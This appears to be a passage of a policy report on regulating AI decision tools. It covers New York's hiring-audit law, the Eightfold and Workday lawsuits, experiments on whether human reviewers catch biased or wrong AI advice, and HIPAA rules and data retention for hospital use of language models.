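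The aud ​its do not measure accuracy. A tool that scored people at random would do extremely well, because about half of every group would score above the median. Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. The law allows test data when an employer has too little real data, but random scores provide no information about the tool.

The median can also hide a gap at the employer's cutoff. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the employer invites the 200 with the highest scores.

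| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as in the audit | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Top 200, as in the hiring process | 130 | 70 | 0.54 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, while women had little more than half the men's chance of an interview.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their sex or race, and in some audits most had not. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. But if another 100 applicants left the question blank, and all of them were women who failed, then only 45 of 200 women passed and the true ratio is 0.45.

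Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, which unrealistically assigns every missing person to the same group, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is still high for a test meant to reassure applicants.

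Even by their own figures, 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are closer than they look, because a report can contain dozens of ratios and a single one below 0.8 places the audit in the 53 per cent.

Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data. Reports on tools from HireVue, which supplies interview and assessment software, appeared on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. These reports seem to share some results. An applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

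### Why New York received few complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its then commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task and few complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller helps explain the last point. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better call routing would only partly solve the problem, because applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it exists.

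The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised better training, technical help from another city office and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look systematically for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. It said, correctly, that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked for any. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account of the main findings matches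 DLA Piper's.

Enforcement may now become tougher. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, this year took over the department, which now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But no fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

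### Eightfold and the candidate's hidden file

Local Law 144 gives applicants figures about groups but no right to correct mistakes about themselves. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are seeking that right in court. They sued Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

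The plaintiffs in a class action against Eightfold allege that the company gathers data such as social media profiles, location and online activity, and predicts how well each person would fit a job. They say it also labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer reads the application (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). They argue that the resulting "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets people see and dispute their credit files (ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026)).

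Eightfold replies that it makes software and is not a reporting agency. In its motion to dismiss, covered in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that the act does not apply to software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use.

The case depends largely on where Eightfold gets its data. If it only sorts the CVs that applicants send to an employer, it resembles a spreadsheet maker, but if it adds information from elsewhere and sells the resulting profile, it looks much more like a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view similar to the applicants' in guidance on hiring scores that it has since withdrawn. The case has moved to federal court, which does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

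If the applicants won, products that add outside data to an application would become more expensive to use. Employers would then have a reason to prefer systems that read only what the applicant submitted, whether these came from a specialist supplier or ran on the employer's own machines. The effect is less clear for a recruiter who asks a chatbot to search the web for a candidate. The result could closely resemble the profiles in the complaint, but nobody would have sold the employer a report.

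### Workday and the supplier's liability

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

Workday argued that it wasn't the employer and so could not be liable under employment discrimination law. Mobley answered that the law also covers an employer's agents, and that Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In July 2024 the court found this plausible enough for the case to continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the court relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's software allegedly automated.

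This gives suppliers a reason to describe their tools as assistants that leave the decision to the recruiter, which also helps their customers stay outside California's rules. But evidence of how people use the tool can contradict that description. A contract that calls the software advisory matters little if an applicant is rejected before anyone at the company has opened the file.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let Mobley represent other applicants aged 40 or over in a nationwide age discrimination claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over neutral practices that affect older people more. Two federal appeals courts have taken the same view, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but the court hearing Mobley's case took the opposite view in 2017. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that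 the age claim is among the claims that have survived motions to dismiss.

The lawyer Heather Bussing concluded that the order of 6 March 2026 in Mobley v. Workday had changed little, though some commentators treated it as important (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). The latest ruling, from June, decided another motion to dismiss. As the law firm Duane Morris points out, it was not a final ruling on the merits, so the court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

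In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end inquiries into practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. That makes private lawsuits like Mobley's more important. His case also covers age and disability, which New York's audits leave out.

The agency theory applies less well to developers of general-purpose models. Workday runs a platform that handles applications for its customers, whereas a chatbot developer has usually not agreed to reject applicants on an employer's behalf. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a frontier model may therefore be solely liable for discrimination. The supplier of a specialist product might share the liability, although it could use the contract to pass the cost back to the employer.

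### Established products and private chatbots

As written, New York's audit rule favours established screening products. A supplier with 40 customers can pool their data and spread the cost of an audit among them. An employer that writes its own instructions for a frontier model needs an audit before it first uses the tool, when it has no results to analyse. It can use test data, but must then consider whether the audit is still valid after it rewrites the instructions or the developer updates the model.

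The published audits are consistent with this advantage but don't prove it. Gerchick and colleagues found 31 organisations posting audits of tools from 22 suppliers, but those figures cover only organisations that published. Showing that the law changed what employers bought would require comparing purchases in New York with those in other cities before and after July 2023.

New York's law does not exempt chatbots. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) emphasises that the law applies to "any computational process" of the listed kinds, but that it leaves employers to determine whether they are covered. A recruiter who pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot and interviews the five it ranks highest is therefore probably using a tool the law covers. If the recruiter rejects the other 45 without reading their CVs, the tool also fits California's definition.

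If a recruiter screened applicants through a private chatbot account, hardly anyone would find out whether the results were biased. A screening product normally keeps its scores, so an auditor can later compare groups. With a private account, the only record may be the recruiter's chat history, and the employer may not know the account exists. To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor would need every CV the recruiter entered, every answer, and each applicant's sex and race.

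It is uncertain how many recruiters privately use chatbots to screen applicants. Wright and colleagues knew of no reliable figure even for the share of employers using specialist hiring tools. Private chatbot use is harder to count, because it leaves no trace in purchasing records and recruiters may not admit to using something their employer has not approved. Audit rules may plausibly push some recruiters towards chatbots, but employers in New York are known only to have declared themselves exempt or gone back to human screening. Some of those human screeners may now be consulting a chatbot, which a survey of the products employers had bought would miss.

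California's rules could discourage recruiters' use of private AI accounts. To stay outside the rules, an employer must be able to show that its reviewers understood the output and considered other information, which requires records. A screening product can supply these records, and so can a frontier model that the employer provides through a company account with fixed instructions and saved answers. An auditor could test such a system properly. In New York, however, it would obviously be a hiring tool and need a yearly audit, an expense the employer could in practice have avoided by leaving recruiters to use their own accounts.

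## Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Many organisations comply with the rules on automated decisions by adding a human reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR, Britain's 2025 Act and California's hiring rules apply in full only when no person is meaningfully involved. Looser rules for decisions with meaningful human involvement make sense if reviewers notice the AI's mistakes. To test whether they do, researchers have given recruiters, bank staff and doctors AI advice, some of it wrong or discriminatory, and recorded their decisions.

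### What the law expects of a reviewer

The EU's data protection authorities explained the test in 2018 guidelines. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Token gestures and routine approval do not count. The organisation should also record in its impact assessment what the reviewer does and at what stage.

Courts look at what reviewers did in practice, as the Amsterdam court did in the case of Uber's deactivated drivers. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself can count as the decision, so adding a clerk who always follows it would probably change little.

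A clerk who has to review 400 loan recommendations in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 72 seconds for each. No law sets a minimum time. That may be long enough to check that an applicant is over 18, but not to read two years of bank statements. The clerk therefore sees little beyond the recommendation and has little basis for rejecting it, even with the authority to do so. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, the clerk has another reason to agree.

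Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. This bias is hard to prove, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal article, concludes that expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. If a clerk rejects two recommendations out of 400, the clerk may be approving the rest blindly, or the system may almost always be right. In hiring, people may also disagree about what the fair result would have been.

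A lender could get better evidence by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

### Professionals who ignored good and bad advice alike

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To create applicants whose real performance it knew, the team first had 528 members of the public spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers in February 2023. They also played a lending game in which each received 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay the lender. On average they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

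The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It was also more accurate, scoring about 92 per cent in the lending task, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair AI.

That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Everyone saw the same six facts about each applicant, and about two thirds of the professionals also saw grades from one of the AIs. The researchers told this group which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

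The reviewers hardly used the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

| How the professionals chose | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
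| Without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| With the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Had they always followed the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| With the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Had they always followed the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and the AI's advice did not help them. The rows for always following the AI probably overstate its performance, because the models were trained on these same applicants.

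The advice did affect discrimination. Without it, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals' preference for Germans did not change. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men instead, and Italians also did worse, according to the team's conference paper (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The longer report finds the bias against women mainly among male professionals, so the overall reversal is less certain than the paper suggests.

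The centre's announcement, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises that people followed both AIs equally but leaves out the 55 per cent figure. The researchers found that the professionals were too reluctant to use the AI, but a reader of the announcement could easily imagine that they approved whatever it recommended. By ignoring most of the generic AI's advice, the professionals probably weakened the effect of its bias towards men, but they also passed over better applicants and followed their own preferences. The most worrying result for lawmakers is that the professionals rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice, even though they knew which kind they were getting.

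Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, and the two AIs were rated equally fair by their users. A bank that asks its reviewers how much they depend on the software will therefore learn little. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests first. They wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

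The task was artificial, because recruiters do not normally use someone's age and income to guess how fast they can add numbers. The professionals might have done better with real applications.

### Participants who copied a biased AI

An American experiment had almost the opposite result. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people, recruited online, to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each screen showed five CVs. Four were from equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was from a clearly unsuitable candidate. Names and club memberships indicated race. Participants had four minutes to pick three people for interview. Because they had to pick three, anyone who rejected the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

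The participants first chose without advice. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI, but based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
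|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. In some conditions, the advice influenced even those who thought it was poor.

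The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI did not mean choosing someone worse. The experiment can't show whether people would also accept an obviously bad recommendation. But close decisions between good candidates are common in hiring, and a biased tool can do a lot of harm in those decisions.

Participants also saw each kind of biased advice only once. A single recommendation of two white men looks harmless, and even a careful reviewer could not have recognised a moderate bias from it. Recruiters who check one shortlist at a time have the same problem.

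The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and ideas. In the study's paper, the drop is only a trend and none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

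The two experiments differed in ways that may explain their results. The European professionals had just stated their own preferences, compared applicants who visibly differed, and earned more for choosing well. The Americans had to choose quickly between similar candidates, so a recommendation could easily sway them. Neither team varied these conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

### Doctors who consult language models

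Medical cases are useful for studying review because experts can usually agree on how good an answer is. The trials can test whether the AI improves the doctor's answers and whether the doctor improves the AI's. The second question is the main one for laws that require a reviewer.

In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

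Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, got better results with a version of GPT-4 they built to assess the case, compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed. Among 70 American doctors, the average score was 75 per cent without AI, 82 when the doctor answered first and 85 when the AI did. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from either group using it. The doctors clearly benefited from the AI, but there is no sign that they improved on its answers.

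Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of skin diseases, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's figures imply that the model was right on 87.5 per cent of the 192 questions that three doctors each rated. The doctors with AI therefore probably did worse than the AI alone, although the two accuracy figures come from slightly different sets of questions.

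Wrong AI advice can make doctors' diagnostic reasoning worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received ChatGPT's normal advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average scores were 85 per cent with the normal advice and 73 per cent with the flawed advice, although the doctors were free to ignore it. A good model would make mistakes in far fewer than half of cases, but rare mistakes could be harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them.

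Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In a trial of a chatbot that helps when patients move from primary care to a specialist, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received its reports from the notes of doctors who had not (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). The doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale, but this does not show whether they would have noticed an incorrect assessment.

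For lenders, the closest evidence is still the banking half of the European experiment, which did not use a language model.

### What makes a reviewer harder to mislead

Wrong AI suggestions mislead even experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

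Giving reviewers more time may make their errors smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, with or without time pressure. Their errors appeared larger under time pressure, but the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion.

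The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should decide before they see the AI's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. An advantage of deciding first is that it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the AI, which a company could show a court as evidence of real involvement.

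Reviewers can also influence the AI. The transcripts suggested that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer after seeing it, despite instructions to assess the case independently. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) similarly found in *Who Does What?* that the role people give a language model can change its answers. An employer that wants a second opinion should therefore keep the recruiter's view out of the prompt.

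Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem. An explanation that helps an applicant contest a result may therefore also give the reviewer another reason to agree with that result.

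Knowing how often the system is wrong might help reviewers decide how much to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from the Lahore University of Management Sciences with no results, describes a plan to test this by telling doctors a model's baseline accuracy. An average error rate gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but they can't use it to identify which recommendations are wrong.

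### When a reviewer adds more errors than they catch

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct a fifth of the errors, which leaves 80. They also wrongly reverse 3 per cent of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 27. The total is 107, so review raises the error rate from 10 to 10.7 per cent.

If the AI's error rate is *e*, and reviewers fix a share *c* of its errors and reverse a share *r* of its correct answers, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. Review reduces errors only if *c* is greater than *r*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In the table, the reviewers stay the same and the AI changes.

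| AI's error rate | After review | Share of errors reviewers must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.1% | 7% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 27% |
| 2% | 4.5% | Impossible, since it exceeds 100% |

The same reviewers can improve the results of an inaccurate AI system but worsen the results of an accurate one, because as accuracy rises there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change by mistake. Review can still be worthwhile if the errors reviewers catch are more serious than the ones they introduce. For example, a hospital might accept 27 unnecessary scans to find 20 missed cancers.

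Reviewers could also concentrate on the cases where the AI is least certain. If the 200 least certain files contain 60 of the 100 errors, the same reviewers catch 12 and introduce about four new ones. The error rate falls to 9.2 per cent for a fifth of the work. This only works if the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors well. In the EU, the organisation would also need an Article 22 exception for the other 800 decisions, because nobody would review them. The law therefore gives the organisation a reason to review every file briefly, even when reviewing fewer files carefully would prevent more errors.

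### Whether a weak safeguard is better than none

Ben Green, a scholar of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. A government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and cite the reviewer as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, who may have had no power to fix the system.

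Stricter rules would not fully solve this problem. In an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green rejected even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure. Green later also pointed to reviewers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its reviewers can oversee it. The public would then examine the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

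The experiments mostly support Green's doubts about routine review, although the European professionals failed by ignoring the AI rather than following it. They provide less evidence on whether oversight rules lead organisations to adopt bad systems. To test this, researchers would need to compare what agencies bought with and without such rules.

The main reply to Green is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. *Better Together*, a legal article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing discrimination. A rejected applicant can explain a gap in their CV to a named person, who can ask questions and be held responsible for the decision. This gives the applicant a hearing even if the reviewer rarely changes the result.

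This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having someone approve 400 files a day. An appeal reviewer sees fewer cases, knows what the person disputes and may receive information the AI never had. In all the experiments, people saw only the file and the advice, so their poor results don't show that appeals fail. A successful appeal can still come too late, as it did for the Austrian energy customer with the KSV1870 score.

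## American hospitals, patient privacy contracts and what AI providers may keep

In the medical trials, researchers chose which model the doctors consulted. American hospitals have less choice because the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts which companies may receive patient data. HIPAA's privacy rules do not set a standard for medical accuracy.

### How HIPAA narrows the choice

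HIPAA applies to health care providers that send bills and similar transactions electronically, to insurers and public programmes such as Medicare, and to clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, according to *Covered Entities*, a page from the Department of Health and Human Services. A hospital that wants a language model to read patients' records and draft their discharge instructions is therefore covered. An AI company usually isn't covered until it handles patient data on the hospital's behalf and becomes a "business associate".

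The hospital then needs a business associate agreement with the company. HHS's *Business Associates* explains that this contract must set out how the company may use the data, rule out other uses and require safeguards. The company may use the data to help the hospital, but not for its own purposes, except for the proper management of its business. Training a general-purpose model on the records would normally count as one of the company's own purposes.

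A hospital doesn't need a patient privacy contract to send a chart to an outside specialist for treatment, or with the postal service that carries it. An AI company fits neither exception, since it isn't a health care provider and does much more than carry the data. Promising not to look at the data doesn't exempt it either, because cloud companies are business associates, and so need the contract, even if they can't read the patient data they hold, according to Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud*. Oregon Health & Science University agreed to a $2.7 million settlement after investigators found patient data on a Google cloud platform without such a contract, HIPAA Journal reports.

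Even with a contract, the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces, exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, but this exemption doesn't obviously cover an AI company. HHS lets hospitals give their own clinicians access to entire records when they treat patients. The hospital has to judge how much data each task requires. Discharge instructions may well require most of the record, while a letter asking an insurer to approve knee surgery hardly requires a psychiatrist's notes. In a version of OpenAI's healthcare contract from November 2024, both parties agree that whatever the hospital sends is the minimum necessary.

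### Removing the patient's identity

A hospital can avoid the contract by removing everything that identifies the patient, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data. HHS describes two methods. In the first, an expert determines and documents that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is very small. In the second, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state and every date more precise than the year, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

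Removing dates from a medical record can hide the order of events. If a patient started an antibiotic on 3 March and developed a rash on 7 March, a model given only "2026" for both can't determine which came first. Staff could replace the dates with intervals such as "four days later", but they would have to do so throughout the doctors' free-text notes.

Software can find identifiers, but small error rates add up. If it finds 99 per cent of them and a record contains 20, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, assuming the misses are independent. De-identification therefore suits research on thousands of old records better than decisions about a patient now in the hospital.

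### The health products of 2026

HIPAA favours suppliers that will sign a patient privacy agreement, whatever kind of model they sell. According to The Decoder, an AI company that does not comply with HIPAA usually cannot get access to hospitals. A hospital that wants a frontier model therefore has to find a developer or cloud company willing to sign, while a hospital that hosts an open-weight model itself does not.

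OpenAI and Anthropic launched products for this market in January 2026. ChatGPT for Healthcare summarises patient information, finds medical evidence with citations and drafts letters to insurers. OpenAI says clinicians always make the final decisions. Some features that don't support HIPAA compliance are off by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026). Digital Health Insights names eight early customers, including HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare connects the company's existing models to medical databases and coding systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency at health systems*.

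Small clinics can now get a frontier model under contract without much negotiation. Eligible customers can accept Anthropic's standard agreement online, and it takes effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. That agreement doesn't cover Claude bought through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. A hospital that buys it there needs an agreement with the cloud company, which may be easier if it already has one.

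A hospital may still get a more limited product than other customers. On Anthropic's HIPAA-ready service, the model can't run code in Anthropic's containers, use stored files or work through the company's managed agents. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) prohibits staff from using the memory feature or agent mode with patient data in ordinary enterprise versions of ChatGPT. A high test score that a model earned with tools like these is weak evidence of how well the version available to a hospital would do.

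### Patients who upload their own records

Patients can also share their records with a chatbot themselves. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health for this purpose, and Anthropic has partnered with the start-up HealthEx to let people ask Claude about their electronic records (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*).

HIPAA usually doesn't apply when a patient shares a medical record with a chatbot. The AI company is working for the patient instead of the hospital, so it is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The record keeps its legal protection in the hospital's system, but protection for the chatbot's copy depends on the company's terms, consumer protection law and, in some states, health privacy statutes.

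If a doctor pastes the same record into a personal chatbot account, the hospital has a problem because its employee has disclosed patient data to a company without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude their consumer plans from their business associate agreements. The model may be the same one the hospital pays for, with advice of the same quality.

### Who checks the medical advice

OpenAI's 2024 healthcare contract required customers to test the service for accuracy in their own use and to restrict it to licensed or otherwise qualified staff. It also disclaimed responsibility for diagnoses and treatment. Hospitals therefore had to do the testing themselves, but the contract didn't specify how many cases to test or what error rate was acceptable.

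The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. Since 2016, federal law has exempted software that supports a health professional's decision, provided it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, so that more software could give a single recommendation without FDA review when only one option is clinically appropriate.

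Independent review is difficult with a language model because its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. A doctor can check a cited study or a dosage table, but not whether the model would have recommended something else for a patient of another race. Under OpenAI's contract, its service is not intended for use as a medical device. A hospital that turned it into an automatic triage system could therefore breach the contract and be responsible for an unauthorised device.

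Anti-discrimination rules also apply to the hospital itself. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rules don't require hospitals to run a statistical test on every tool.

Since January 2025, separate transparency rules have required companies that make certified health record software to let hospitals see information about the predictive AI they supply, including its training data and any tests for validity and fairness. HHS proposed removing this requirement in December 2025, so hospitals can't count on having this information in future. The requirement covers AI supplied with the record software, so it has never helped much with a chatbot that staff open in a separate window.

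### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let AI make some prescribing decisions that normally need a doctor, and the state's conditions, not privacy law, provide the oversight. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

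Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample.

These numbers are enough to catch frequent mistakes. If the physician finds no serious error among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. With 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. The usual shortcut for estimating the limit is to divide three by the number of cases. This may be good enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

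The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error, which the experiments with doctors give reason to doubt. Still, Utah limits what the AI may prescribe and loosens oversight only after a set number of cases have been reviewed, whereas a business associate agreement does not commit a hospital to do either.

### What AI companies keep

HIPAA doesn't require zero data retention, though hospitals often ask for it. The law allows a supplier acting as a business associate to hold patient data if it protects the data and uses it only as agreed. Anthropic says its HIPAA-ready services do not need zero retention.

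OpenAI's contract used to be stricter than the law. In the 2024 version, hospitals could send patient data through OpenAI's programming interface only with zero retention. By January 2026, OpenAI also accepted "modified abuse monitoring", which keeps customers' text out of the logs used to detect misuse but lets some features store it. OpenAI's *Your data* now lists more options. The table compares the main arrangements for software that connects to the companies' models.

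| Arrangement | What the provider keeps | Review by the provider's staff | Patient data allowed with an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard terms | Logs that may contain prompts and answers, usually for up to 30 days | Possible | No |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No prompts or answers, with a few exceptions | No, with a few exceptions | Yes |
| OpenAI, private retention | Encrypted prompts and answers | Only if the law requires it | Yes |
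| OpenAI, safety retention | Prompts and answers that automated checks flag | Possible for flagged content | Yes |
| Anthropic, HIPAA-ready service with its strongest models | Prompts and answers for 30 days | Possible for flagged content | Yes |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | No prompts or answers, unless flagged or legally required | Possible for flagged content | Yes |

Zero data retention has exceptions. Under its guide, OpenAI may indefinitely keep data about its automated safety checks, such as the type of alert, the date and a confidence score, but not the patient's text. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. OpenAI retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so a children's hospital that uploads clinical photographs should ask what happens after the software flags one by mistake.

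OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. A hospital that had promised patients that nobody else would store their data would then have to stop using the model or break its promise.

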